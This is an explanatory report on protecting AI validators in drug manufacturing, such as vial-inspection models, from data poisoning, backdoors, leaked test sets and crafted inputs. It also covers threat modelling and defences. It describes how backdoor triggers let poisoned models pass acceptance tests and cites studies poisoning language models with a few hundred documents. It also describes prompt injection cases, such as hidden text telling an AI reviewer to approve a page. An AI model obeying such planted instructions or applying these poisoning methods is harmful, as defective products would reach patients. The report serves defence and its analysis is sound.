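# Protecting AI-based validation from tampered data, exposed training data and crafted inputs

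## What AI-based validation is and how an attack can make it wrong

Validation is documented proof that a product, process or system meets its stated requirements. For example, a drug maker validates a sterilising step before selling the product, and a software firm validates a release against its specification. The *Glossary* of the European Union's rules for making medicines, known as good manufacturing practice (GMP), defines validation as proving that a procedure, process, material or system "actually leads to the expected results".

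AI-based validation gives part of that work to a machine-learning model, a program whose behaviour comes from examples rather than written rules. For example, a camera photographs a vial, the model scores the picture, and the score determines whether the vial goes to packaging or is rejected. An AI validator is a machine-learning system that makes or supports such an accept-or-reject decision. An attacker who wants a bad product accepted can alter data the validator depends on, read confidential data, or craft an input that misleads the validator.

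### Three meanings of one word

Validation, in its established sense, means proving that a product or process is fit, and an AI validator helps with that job. But the validator is itself equipment, so someone also has to prove that the model is fit. *Integration of deep generative Anomaly Detection algorithm in high-speed industrial line* (Ferrari, Zanarini and colleagues, 2026) describes such a proof for a model that inspects strips of plastic vials. The client supplied a kit of 141 defective and 120 good products. The machine inspected each product ten times, and a product counted as correctly classified only if at least seven of the ten runs were right. To pass, the machine had to do at least as well as human inspectors on the same kit.

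Machine-learning engineers use "validation" differently. Their "validation set" is a group of examples they hold back during development to help them choose settings, and it proves nothing to a customer or an inspector. Both senses appear in the vial paper, where 10% of the development images are "validation" data and the ten-run trial is "industrial validation". In draft guidance on medical devices, FDA (2025), the US medicines and devices regulator, asked manufacturers to stop using the word for training and tuning. "Tuning data" is a clearer name for the engineers' set. The difference also matters for security, because developers adjust a model until it does well on its tuning data, so a good score on that data is weak evidence of the model's performance or security.

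### Where AI validators work

In visual inspection, cameras photograph each item and a model checks the images for cracks, particles or wrong fill levels. With liquids, much of the difficulty is telling a foreign particle from a moving bubble. At the drug maker GSK, Mandal, Rachidi and colleagues used models to count colonies of bacteria and mould on Petri dishes, a routine check for contamination in vaccine plants (*Beyond Human Performance*, 2026).

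Continuous process monitoring tracks a process while it runs. *Human-in-the-Loop AI Use in Ongoing Process Verification in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (Romero-Obon, Rouaz-El-Hajoui and colleagues, 2025) reviews systems in which models read measurements from sensors and laboratory systems and flag drift before it spoils a batch. Some models predict properties that would otherwise need a laboratory test, such as how a tablet will dissolve.

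Other models review records. *Transforming pharmaceutical quality assurance and validation through artificial intelligence* (Adhao, Ambhore and Chaudhari, 2026) describes systems that read electronic batch records (the log of how the factory made each batch) during production and alert quality staff to discrepancies. Romero-Obon and colleagues cover a related use, sorting reports of problems into groups and suggesting a remedy for each.

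In software checking, models write and run test cases and use past faults to predict where new ones are likely. Adhao and colleagues argue for this in general terms, without measurements.

A language model can also grade a document against a list of written requirements and return a verdict with reasons. *AIVV* (Kwon, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system for a simulated underwater vehicle, in which three language models compare a sensor alarm with requirements in ordinary language and decide by majority vote whether the failure is real. Draft European rules, PIC/S's *Annex 22*, would keep language models out of decisions that directly affect patient safety or product quality, though the European Medicines Agency was reassessing that exclusion in 2026, according to GMP Publishing's news item *Annex 22*.

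### One decision, from camera to release

In this invented example, a factory inspects 100,000 vials a day, and 500 of them are defective. One of the 500 has a hairline crack.

A camera photographs the item, and the picture goes to an image store, which may be a server beside the production line or cloud storage. Software then prepares the picture for the model. Ferrari and colleagues take three photographs of each five-vial strip and divide every vial into four regions, so one strip yields 60 small images.

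Each image goes through the model file, which holds the numbers produced by training. The model learns from training data, a set of labelled examples that are stored separately. In the invented factory, these are pictures that inspectors have marked "good" or "defective". Ferrari and colleagues used only good vials. They photographed 782 strips in ten passes each, with 18 pictures per pass and 20 regions per picture, for a total of 2,815,200 images. Their model learns to redraw a normal vial. If a vial is cracked, the model redraws that spot badly, and the score is the mismatch between the picture and the redrawing.

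The software compares the score with a threshold and sends the vial to the reject bin if the score is higher. The threshold is a number in the system's settings; for one region of the vial, Ferrari and colleagues at one stage used 0.015589. Lowering it makes the line reject more vials, including good ones, and raising it lets cracked vials through, even if nobody has touched the model.

The verdict then goes into a results database, and from there into the quality system, where it becomes part of the batch record. At GSK the results database is Postgres and the quality system is SAP's. An audit trail, which is a protected log of who read or changed what and when, runs alongside these stores. Finally, a person with the authority to release the batch reads the record and signs. With 100,000 vials a day, that person reads totals and exceptions and will not look at the picture of the crack. Niazi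 (2025), in *Regulatory Perspectives for AI/ML Implementation in Pharmaceutical GMP Environments*, uses the industry's term "digital thread" for this kind of unbroken chain, which in a drug plant starts with raw material testing.

One more store, the test set, was used before the line started running. It is a collection of examples that the developers keep out of training and use to measure whether the finished model is good enough. The factory's test set has 1,000 pictures of defective vials and 5,000 of good ones. The factory requires a catch rate of at least 98%. The catch rate, which statisticians call sensitivity, is the share of truly defective items that the validator rejects. The model caught 985 of the 1,000 defective vials, or 98.5%, so it passed. The test set includes pictures of good vials because a model that rejected everything would have a perfect catch rate.

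What a catch rate means for patients is simple arithmetic:

missed defects per day = defective vials per day × (1 − catch rate)

At 98.5%, the average number of missed defects is 500 × 0.015 = 7.5 a day. It rises to 10 at the 98% limit and to 500 × 0.05 = 25 at 95%.

The model passed narrowly. Six more misses would have made it fail, and chance alone typically moves a result like this by about four pictures. A 95% model would still fail by a wide margin, because it would catch only about 950 of the 1,000. An attacker who wants 25 cracked vials a day to leave the factory therefore has to get a bad model past the test or make a good one go wrong afterwards.

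### Three threats

An attacker who can write to the training data can relabel pictures of cracked vials as good, so the next version of the model learns that cracks are normal. Adding or altering training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants is called poisoning. Crude poisoning lowers the catch rate, and a test on untampered data shows the drop. A backdoor is a learned fault that appears only when the input contains a chosen mark, called the trigger. It is harder to find because the model can still score 98.5% on test pictures without the trigger. An attacker can also leave the training data alone and alter something later in the process, such as the model file, the threshold or the stored results.

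Reading data without permission can also make validation wrong, even if no file is changed. Suppose a contractor who is building the model gets a copy of the test set. If the contractor trains the model on those 6,000 pictures, it can score 98.5% in the validation report but only 95% on new vials on the line, no better than before. If the training data describe patients, the leak is itself a harm, and an attacker may not even need the files. The attacker may be able to use membership inference, which means working out from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data.

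Read access also helps with other attacks. An attacker who can see the data, code or model but not change them may still gain the information needed for a stronger attack, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a classification of attacks from the US standards institute NIST. An attack is white-box if the attacker knows the model's internals and black-box if not. In a black-box attack, the attacker may have to learn about the model by sending it inputs and observing the outputs.

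The remaining threat is the adversarial input, which somebody crafts at the time of use to make a model decide wrongly. On the vial line, a small printed pattern could pull the score of a cracked vial under the threshold, while a human inspector would still see the crack. Vassilev and colleagues cite a similar mistake by road vision systems, which classified altered stop signs as speed limits. The equivalent attack on a language model is prompt injection, which places text in the material under review that the model treats as an instruction. For example, a supplier's certificate might contain a line telling the grader to approve it.

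Security specialists would call the copied test set a loss of confidentiality, which means that only people entitled to read something can read it. Poisoning and crafted inputs are attacks on integrity: data should be as their owners left them, and a system should do what its owners built it to do. Vassilev and colleagues define an integrity violation as deliberate interference that makes a system "misperform against its intended objectives" and produce the predictions the attacker wants. They put leaks of training data and model details under "privacy compromise", because researchers on attacks against machine learning tend to say "privacy" where traditional computer security says "confidentiality". (They also have a category for attacks on availability, which stop a system from working. A stopped inspection line is expensive, but it passes no cracked vials.)

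An AI system can make a wrong decision even when nobody has tampered with its files. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any part of the file changes, and a digital signature is a cryptographic mark showing who approved a file and that it has not changed since. If the factory made either one before the attack and checks it afterwards, the check exposes a relabelled picture or a swapped model file. Neither helps against the cracked vial with the printed pattern, because the camera recorded exactly what was in front of it and the model file is the approved one, so every hash matches. Hashes and signatures also do not stop anyone from copying a file.

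### Why a compromised validator is worse than an ordinary breach

An ordinary breach usually causes a loss that someone can eventually identify, such as customer records for sale or servers that no longer start. Intrusion detection, which monitors networks, computers and logs for signs of unauthorised activity, may catch the break-in. But a compromised validator keeps working, and when it passes a cracked vial, it records a time, a score and the word "accept", just as it does for a sound one.

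The paperwork is therefore a poor guide to whether the verdict is correct. According to Niazi, GMP requires data to be attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original, accurate, complete, consistent, enduring and available. The false "accept" can meet every requirement except accuracy, which an auditor cannot check from the verdict alone. That check requires the vial, or at least an untampered picture and a person to look at it.

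Daily totals also do little to reveal the change. The line rejects an average of 492.5 of its 500 defective vials a day at a catch rate of 98.5%, and 475 at 95%, a drop of 17.5. If defects arise independently of one another, their number already varies by about 22 from day to day (the square root of 500), which hides a drop of that size. A month of counts would show it, but the factory measures its defect rate mainly with the validator, and better production would also reduce rejects. By the end of that month, about 525 more defective vials would have gone out than under the validated model, each with a record of having passed.

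People might notice problems that the totals don't show, but only if they still check the results. At GSK, two models independently count the colonies on each usable plate, and when the counts agree within 5%, the result goes into the quality records without human review. Mandal and colleagues report that the system cut human checking by 85%. Comparing the counts is a sensible guard against an error by one model, but it is much less effective if somebody altered the picture before either model received it, since both would count colonies on the same false picture and could easily agree.

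## Deciding which attackers and entry points matter most

A factory cannot guard every picture, file and setting equally well. To decide where to put the effort, security engineers write a threat model, which describes what needs protection, who could reach it, what each of those people wants, and what each can read or change. For an AI validator, it helps to work backwards from the outcome to prevent. On the vial line, that outcome is a cracked vial with "accept" in its record, and the threat model should list everything that could cause it.

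### What needs protection, and from whom

*Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) sorts the assets of a machine-learning system into five layers: data, software, storage, computers and network. The data layer includes passwords, cryptographic keys, source code and the model itself. On the vial line, the inventory covers the training pictures and their labels, the test set, the model file, the image store, the results database, the audit trail and the passwords to all of these. It must also include the threshold, which could easily be left off a generic list because it is only one number in a settings file.

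The next step is to identify the possible attackers. An employee may want to meet an output target or hide a mistake, and already has a working password. The model vendor wants to pass the acceptance test and collect the fee. A data supplier, such as a firm that labels pictures, may only want to finish quickly, but a bribed labeller can choose which cracks to call normal. An outside intruder may be after a ransom, trade secrets or sabotage, but has to break in first. The maker of the item being inspected is also a possible attacker.

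Foundjem and colleagues divide threats into insider and outsider ones, which is a little coarse for this purpose because what matters here is access. A vendor's engineer with a remote login works for another company but has an insider's access. Attackers also differ in how much they know about the model. Foundjem and colleagues place the grey-box attack, made with partial knowledge, between white-box and black-box attacks. An engineer who has left the vendor and remembers the model's design, but has no copy of the model file, could make one.

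### The party being checked

Suppose the drug's owner pays a contractor to fill the vials and then inspects them on its own line. The contractor loses money when the validator rejects vials, and it supplies every object the camera sees. It needs no password or network connection to reach the validator, because delivering vials is its job. If the owner returns rejects with reasons, the contractor also gets a steady supply of verdicts to learn from, which is what a black-box attacker needs.

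The contractor has little reason to tamper for a small drop in the catch rate, since going from 98.5% to 95% would save it only 17.5 vials a day. It has more reason to hide a bad batch. Suppose the factory investigates any batch in which it rejects more than 1% of the vials, and a filling fault leaves 3,000 of the day's 100,000 defective. To keep rejects at or below 1,000, the contractor needs the catch rate to fall to about a third, but only on that day. It would therefore want an inspection fault that somebody can switch on, such as a raised threshold, a backdoor or a printed mark, rather than a model that is slightly worse every day.

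The same conflict of interest appears whenever the party being checked also prepares the material for the check, as when a supplier writes the certificate that a language model grades or a programmer writes the code that a model reviews.

### Entry points on the vial line

For the invented factory, the exercise gives six entry points.

| Entry point | Who can reach it | What they can do there | Result |
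|---|---|---|---|
| Training pictures and labels | Labelling firm, model vendor | Relabel cracked vials as good | The next model accepts cracks |
| Test set | Model vendor, quality staff | Copy it and train on it | A weak model passes its validation |
| Model file | Model vendor, IT administrator, intruder | Replace it, or copy it for study | A different model decides, or a crafted mark becomes easier to design |
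| Threshold | Line engineers | Raise it | Cracked vials of every kind pass |
| The vial in front of the camera | Filling contractor, glass supplier | Add a mark that lowers the score | Marked vials pass |
| Results database | Database administrator, intruder | Change verdicts and totals | A bad batch looks ordinary at release |

Every row names someone with a legitimate reason to be there. Keeping strangers off the network helps against the intruder in two of the rows but does little about the rest. The last row also differs from the others because the vial is already in the reject bin or the packaging hall by the time a verdict reaches the database. A false entry there doesn't change where the vial goes, but it deceives the person who signs for the batch.

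Names that recur in the second column deserve attention. The model vendor appears three times, and its access to both the training pictures and the test set is particularly bad, because a vendor who controls both can poison the pictures and adjust the test set to hide it. *The AI Paradox* (Maruccia and Costa, 2025), an article for the pharmaceutical industry, argues for this reason that training and test data need independent control.

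### Scoring two of them

Drug makers already rank risks. A common method is to rank each possible failure for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three ranks. With ranks from 1 to 5, where 5 is worst, the team at the invented factory might score two rows like this.

A raised threshold gets 5 for severity because it affects every vial. It gets 4 for likelihood because several engineers can change the setting and the change takes no skill. It gets 1 for detection because quality staff compare the setting with its approved value every morning. The score is 5 × 4 × 1 = 20.

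A printed mark gets 3 for severity, because it lets through only the vials that carry it, and 2 for likelihood, because its designer has to learn how the model reacts. It gets 4 for detection, because every file is intact and only a person looking at the vial would notice the mark. The score is 3 × 2 × 4 = 24, which puts the printed mark at the top of the list.

That order depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers. A rank of 4 means "worse than 3", but not how much worse. A colleague who thinks each step is twice as bad as the one before could number the same five steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. The threshold would then score 16 × 8 × 1 = 128 and the mark 4 × 2 × 8 = 64, which reverses the order even though nobody has changed their mind about either attack.

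A one-step change in rank also affects the product unevenly. If the morning comparison becomes unreliable and the threshold's detection rank goes from 1 to 2, its score doubles to 40. If the printed mark's detection rank goes from 4 to 5, its score rises by only a quarter. A very unlikely catastrophe (5 × 1 × 4) gets the same score as a constant nuisance (1 × 5 × 4). Multiplication is fine for measured quantities, such as 500 defective vials times a 1.5% miss rate, but ranks are not measurements. A factory that keeps the method should therefore at least require a control for every failure of severity 5, whatever its total score.

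### An attacker chooses

Estimating the likelihood of an attack is a more serious problem than choosing how to number it, because attackers look for the weak point and target it. Past attacks are therefore a less reliable guide to the future than past equipment failures. A camera lamp, for example, fails at some average rate, so last year's failures are a fair guide to next year's.

Suppose a corrupt employee with wide access would succeed 40% of the time by raising the threshold, 15% by editing the database and 5% by relabelling pictures. The factory's exposure is 40%, not the 20% average, because the employee will choose the method most likely to work. If the factory locks the threshold and cuts that method's chance of success to 1%, the employee will edit the database instead, so exposure falls only to 15%. The factory has to repeat this calculation for each attacker. The filling contractor,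 for example, can reach only the vial, so locking the threshold does nothing to stop the contractor.

The US regulator takes a similar view of medical devices. Its February 2026 guidance, in a passage quoted by the vendor Censinet, rules out estimating the likelihood of a security incident from historical data or modelling. Censinet advises scoring exploitability, or how easily somebody could carry out the attack, together with the harm to patients. FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) also treats the exploitation of known weaknesses as a reasonably foreseeable failure, and warns that a device with a small software risk may still have a significant security risk. The guidance is non-binding and a vial line is not a medical device, but the warning fits the threshold well because it is about the simplest software on the line, unlikely to fail by itself and very easy to abuse.

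Cost matters as well as ease. A rational attacker weighs

expected gain = chance of success × value of a wrong "accept" − cost of the attempt

An attacker with a 1% chance of winning €100,000 has no financial reason to make an attempt that costs €50,000. At €500, an attempt is profitable on average, and the attacker can afford to try again elsewhere.

Attacks can also combine, and scoring each row separately misses this. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) gives examples. Poisoning can make membership inference easier, and a stolen copy of a model can help in crafting inputs. Combining attacks does not always help the attacker, though. In one study the paper cites, a backdoor made the model harder to copy. On the vial line, somebody at the vendor could pass the model file to the filling contractor. The contractor's attack would then change from black-box to white-box,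 and if its likelihood rank rose from 2 to 4, the printed mark's score would double to 48. A useful threat model therefore traces whole routes, from what an attacker already has to the false "accept", and gives the easiest route top priority for defence.

### What has happened outside the laboratory

Public evidence of attacks on working AI validators is thin. Foundjem and colleagues assembled 93 threats to machine-learning systems. They took 26 from ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on machine learning, and 12 from the AI Incident Database. The other 55 (59%) came from research papers, which may describe attacks that have never happened in practice. The pharmaceutical literature also leans towards hypothetical attacks. Maruccia and Costa describe how poisoned data could corrupt quality monitoring or the tools that support batch release, allowing out-of-specification products to be released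 "without any immediate sign of compromise". They present this as a possibility, supported so far by poisoning experiments.

In December 2025 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported a web page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount, invented customer comments and hidden text meant to make an AI ad reviewer approve it. According to Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026, this was the first reported case of its kind that the team knew of, and the team had not confirmed that any such attack had succeeded against a working ad reviewer. Palo Alto Networks sells protection against these attacks, so it has an interest in finding them, but the page itself is good evidence of intent. The attacker was the party being checked and didn't have to break into anything. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues,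 2026) also lists site owners and contributors among those who can plant such text. Hidden instructions had appeared earlier in job applications and academic manuscripts.

The best-known breach in medicines regulation shows what an attacker can do with read access, although it involved no AI validator. In late 2020 intruders got into the systems of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) while it was assessing the first COVID-19 vaccines. Pfizer, BioNTech and Moderna acknowledged that the intruders had accessed documents from their submissions, according to RAPS (2021), a society for regulatory professionals. Some of the documents appeared online in January 2021. On 15 January EMA announced that the perpetrators had "manipulated" some of the correspondence before publishing it, in a way that could undermine trust in vaccines.

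In a later, more precise statement, EMA explained that the individual emails were authentic, but that the perpetrators had selected and combined material from different users, made screenshots from several mailboxes and added their own titles. EMA described changes to the published copies and reported no delay to its vaccine evaluations. A hash of each original could have shown that a montage was not an EMA file, but not that it was misleading, since the words in the emails were real. EMA's better answer was that an official laboratory in the EU independently controls every batch of vaccine, a check that did not depend on the leaked papers.

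Ordinary break-ins, meanwhile, have become easier to carry out. On 3 November 2026 the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen exploitation increase in step with the number of newly discovered weaknesses. Three weeks later NCSC officials described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Johnson (2026) in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The rise had apparently begun before the warning, so a likelihood rank that a factory chose in October from published incidents would already have been out of date.

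The attackers used software built for authorised security testing, in which AI agents look for weaknesses and try them one after another. Johnson reports that an agent with only rudimentary instructions found and exploited a database weakness at a healthcare organisation in Argentina within 90 minutes. The NCSC officials stressed that none of the weaknesses were new and that good practice would have prevented nearly everything they had seen. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) notes that the tools are also noisy and therefore easy to detect, though the NCSC expects that this may change if later ones favour stealth. In December the agency wrote in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in frontier AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". On the vial line, the change mainly affects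 the model file and the results database, the two rows that involve an intruder, and matters much less for the contractor with a printed vial.

Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October 2026, compared with fewer than 200 a month from April to June, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives a total of 303 for September, so the daily rate rose about fivefold, from 10 to 52. However, one break-in at a cloud provider can produce reports from many of its customers, and AI's role in many of these cases is suspected but not confirmed. The count also leaves out financial and telecommunications firms.

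Japan's regulator can count these cases because companies must report leaks of personal data. Raising a validator's threshold doesn't leak personal data, so such an attack would not appear in those figures. The factory may not notice it either, since a compromised validator keeps producing orderly records. The scarcity of public cases is some evidence that attacks with large, obvious consequences are rare, and perhaps that criminals still find it easier to make money from ransom and theft, but it is weak evidence about how common quiet attacks are.

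A lack of reported attacks is weak evidence that attacks are rare. If 300 factories ran AI validators for a year and none reported an attack, a standard statistical rule (three divided by the number of cases) would put the yearly attack rate below about 1% per factory, with 95% confidence. That assumes every attack is detected and reported. If only one in ten is, the rate could be as high as 10%, or about 30 compromised factories.

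## Keeping altered examples out of the training data

The invented factory trains its model on 20,000 labelled pictures, 2,000 of them labelled "defective". The labelling firm and the model vendor can both change this collection, and the filling contractor supplies the vials shown in the pictures. An attack on the collection happens months before a bad vial reaches the line. The factory itself then tests and approves the resulting model, so the approved file is already compromised.

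### Wrong labels

The simplest poisoning changes labels, for example by marking cracked vials as "good". *Poisoning Object Detection Models for Surface Defect Inspection in Steel Manufacturing* (2026) found that, on pictures from the steel industry, wrong labels in less than 12% of the training data could make the model seriously misjudge the size and importance of defects. Altering the pictures themselves had little effect, even when the attacker altered more than half of those in a class. At the invented factory, 12% would be 2,400 pictures, more than all its pictures of defects, so an attack on that scale would be hard to hide.

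Some inspection models, including the one Ferrari and colleagues built, learn only from good items. An attacker has no "defective" labels to change but can slip defective items in among the good ones. *TailedCore* (2025) explains how this affects models that compare new pictures with stored patches of normal ones. If the stored patches include a defect, similar defects get a low anomaly score and pass. *SoftPatch+* (2024) found that the performance scores of PatchCore, a model of this type, fell sharply as the share of defective samples in its training data rose. Both studies deal with accidental contamination, which can easily happen when a factory overlooks a few bad items, but a deliberate attack would work the same way.

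Crude relabelling also lowers the catch rate on an honest test set, so a careful attacker aims at one kind of mistake. Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PoiCGAN*, attacked industrial image classifiers built by federated learning, in which several parties train a model together by exchanging model updates instead of pictures. One dishonest participant generated pictures of one class labelled as another. The attack's success rate was 83.97% higher than with earlier methods, and accuracy on the main task fell by less than 8.87%. Even a much smaller loss would be too much at the invented factory, where six more misses would have failed the model. But federated learning also removes an important safeguard, because participants cannot look at each other's pictures.

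### Correct labels on altered pictures

An attacker can also leave every label correct and change the pictures slightly, so that the model learns an association that people don't notice. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, placed 500 such pictures among the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a research set of small photographs in ten classes. They tested three attack methods, each meant to make the trained model misclassify one chosen picture. Two methods succeeded in 75% to 100% of trials, and the third in 15% to 35%.

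The attackers in these trials knew the model's design or the pretrained part it was built on, which may be why altered pictures had a much larger effect here than in the steel experiment. The attack is also less useful on a vial line than these success rates suggest, because nobody can know in advance exactly what picture the camera will take of a particular cracked vial, so an attacker needs a fault that works on any vial.

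### Why a backdoor passes the acceptance test

Suppose the vendor added 100 of the 20,000 training pictures, each showing a cracked vial with a small printed dot and labeled "good". The model learns that a dot means "good", whatever else is in the picture. The test set contains no dots, so the model still scores 98.5% and passes. On the production line, it releases every cracked vial with a dot.

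If a share *m* of the defective test pictures carried the dot, the result would be

measured catch rate = 98.5% × (1 − *m*)

Six dotted pictures among the test set's 1,000 defective vials would push the expected result below the 98% limit, but the attacker has no reason to supply them. Adding more ordinary pictures doesn't help, because a test set ten times as large would measure the 98.5% more precisely but still contain no dotted pictures.

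The backdoor also suits the filling contractor from the threat model, who wants to hide 3,000 defective vials in a day's 100,000. The contractor doesn't need to know which vials are defective. If two-thirds of all the vials carry the dot, about 1,000 defective ones remain unmarked, and the line rejects 985 of those, just under the 1,000 rejects that would start an investigation.

*BadSAD* (Cheng, Xu and Yuan, 2024) tested backdoors in an image anomaly detector, which learns what normal pictures have in common and scores a new picture by its distance from them. The trigger was four white squares in the corners of the picture. The tests used three standard collections (handwritten digits, clothing and photographs) rather than factory pictures. The table shows how often, on average, the detector accepted an abnormal picture as normal when it carried the trigger.

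| What the attacker did during training | Digits | Clothing | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 2% | 27% |
| Marked some normal pictures and left their labels correct | 4% | 19% | 55% |
| Marked some abnormal pictures and labelled them normal | 85% | 80% | 71% |
| Marked normal pictures and controlled the training method | 97% | 93% | 87% |

These differences matter when deciding whom to guard against. The filling contractor could carry out the attack in the second row without altering any files, by delivering good vials with a mark on them while the factory collects its training pictures, but the results in that row are poor or uneven. The attack in the third row requires access to the labels, which the labelling firm has. The attack in the fourth row requires the attacker to run the training, as the vendor does.

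On digits, the detector trained with false labels did slightly better on ordinary pictures than the clean one, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the attack. The full attack on photographs was easier to notice because it lowered the detector's ordinary score from 77 to 67, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Cheng and colleagues found that changing the threshold did not solve the problem, because the settings that kept detection good also kept the backdoor working. *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) reports the same pattern in a model that classifies faults in physical equipment, which performed normally on clean data and failed on data with the trigger.

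Iwamatsu, Ito and Aoki (2025), in *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods*, attacked a validator in everyday use, the face-spoofing detector, which decides whether a camera is pointed at a live person or at a photograph or screen. The team chose one spoof image as the trigger and embedded its features in training pictures of live faces, with hardly any visible change. The detector accepted the chosen spoof every time in one trial with an injection rate of 50% and in another at 60%. In the 60% trial, the detector's ordinary error rate fell from 2.56% to 1.98%. In a third trial, at 80%, the attack worked only 43% of the time.

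The attack may be less realistic than the paper claims, because an attacker who can replace half of the live faces already controls much of the collection. The paper's table shows the error rate rising from 12.68% to 19.06% in the first trial, although the paper describes accuracy as almost unchanged. A competent acceptance test should detect that increase. The 60% trial is more worrying, because the poisoned model would have scored better than the clean one on a test of ordinary accuracy.

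### Models that arrive already compromised

Many developers start from a pretrained model, which another organisation has trained on a large general dataset. For pictures, this is often an encoder, which turns each picture into a list of numbers, and the developer trains a small decision step that uses those numbers. According to *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a single compromised encoder passes its backdoor on to all the tasks built on it. The factory could check all 20,000 of its own pictures, find nothing wrong, and still get a model with a backdoor.

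The problem is larger for language models because their makers train them on text from the public web. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how much text an attacker would have to plant. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each model's training data, meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

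The attack failed with 100 altered documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In the largest, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The attack's success depended on the number of altered documents and hardly on their percentage of the training text. The same was true when the team trained a finished 8-billion-parameter model further to make it obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

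For a document grader, a false "approved" is a more serious fault than gibberish. Souly and colleagues did not test whether more complex behaviour needs more poisoned documents, or whether their backdoors survive the further training that turns a raw model into a commercial assistant. *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) partly answers the second question. When 0.1% of the original training data was poisoned, three of four attacks still had a measurable effect after that further training, and the gibberish attack needed only 0.001%.

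Poisoned text can also do harm without a trigger. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Nature Medicine, 2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues replaced 0.001% of the training text in a widely used collection with medical misinformation. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, this meant 2,000 articles about vaccines in one experiment, and harmful output rose by 4.8%. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the standard medical benchmarks, so a drug maker who chose a language model by its benchmark scores would have had no warning of the poisoning.

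Alber and colleagues also built a safeguard that compares a model's output with a database of established medical relationships. It caught 91.9% of harmful content. About one in five of its alarms was false, according to the precision figure in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*. The method can't check whether a particular vial has a crack, because no database of facts exists for that question.

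The figure of 250 can't be assumed to hold for images. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* describes a radiology system corrupted by 250 bad images in a million, but the case is hypothetical. Attacks on the face detectors needed injection rates of 50% or more. Still, a purity rule written only as a percentage is risky. A factory that tolerates 1% bad examples in a set of 20,000 tolerates 200 of them, twice as many as the vendor used in the invented backdoor.

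### Approved sources and checks at intake

The first defence is to decide who may supply examples and to record where each one came from. For a vial picture, the record should include the camera, the date, the batch, the person who labelled it and every later change. A hash computed at capture lets the factory detect later alterations. For a pretrained model, the record should include the supplier and the exact version.

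This blocks some easy ways of getting altered examples into the training data. *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (2026) lists several, including a poisoned data set on a public hosting site, a counterfeit copy of a genuine one, and a bribed or infiltrated labelling firm. An approved web address isn't enough, though. Han and colleagues cite research showing that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of a collection of 400 million web images, or about 40,000 images, by buying expired domains that the collection still pointed to.

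Origin records also limit the damage later. If one of five labellers turns out to be corrupt, the factory can remove that person's 4,000 pictures and keep the other 16,000. Keeping the records takes clerical work, and the factory loses old pictures whose history nobody wrote down. The records also don't reveal dishonesty by an approved source. They would correctly name a bribed labeller beside every false label and correctly list the contractor as the source of the marked vial.

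Intake checks should therefore inspect the examples themselves. Counting labels is easy, but it is a weak check. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) points out that real collections are already uneven, so a surplus in one class does not prove tampering. The vendor's 100 false labels would increase the factory's examples of good vials by less than 1%.

A second labeller who works for a different firm and can't see the first label is much better. Any competent labeller would reject a cracked vial, which would expose a false "good" label. At ten seconds a picture, relabelling all 20,000 would take about 56 hours, and the labour would cost little compared with a recall. The factory could also check a random sample. If 100 of the pictures are bad and the inspector recognises every bad one, checking 600 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one.

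Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of subtle alterations to correctly labelled examples. If an inspector recognises only 14% of the bad pictures, the sample has to grow from 600 to about 4,200 for the same 95% chance, and the inspector will also raise false alarms. The factory can't even sample the text behind a language model, because only the supplier has it. According to *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, comprehensive screening by experts would be impractical and too expensive for suppliers too.

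### Statistical filtering

Software can remove examples that differ from the rest. This requires no verified pictures and no knowledge of the attack, but the software can't distinguish malicious examples from harmless unusual ones. *TailedCore* examined a filter that discards the 15% of image patches that look most unusual, and found that it removed most of the patches from classes with few examples. On the vial line, such a filter would also remove most of the patches showing a legitimate but rare type of glass, and the finished model might then reject every vial made of it.

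Han and colleagues compared their own method, SAGE, with several filters on the same poisoned collections. These are the averages for one attack, which succeeded in 95% of trials without a defense.

| Defence | Altered pictures found, of 500 | Pictures removed, of 50,000 | Attack still succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep k-NN | 39 | 225 | 10% |
| Meta-Sift | 51 | 1,000 | 40% |
| EPIC | 60 | 20,174 | 5% |
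| SAGE | 480 | 897 | 5% |

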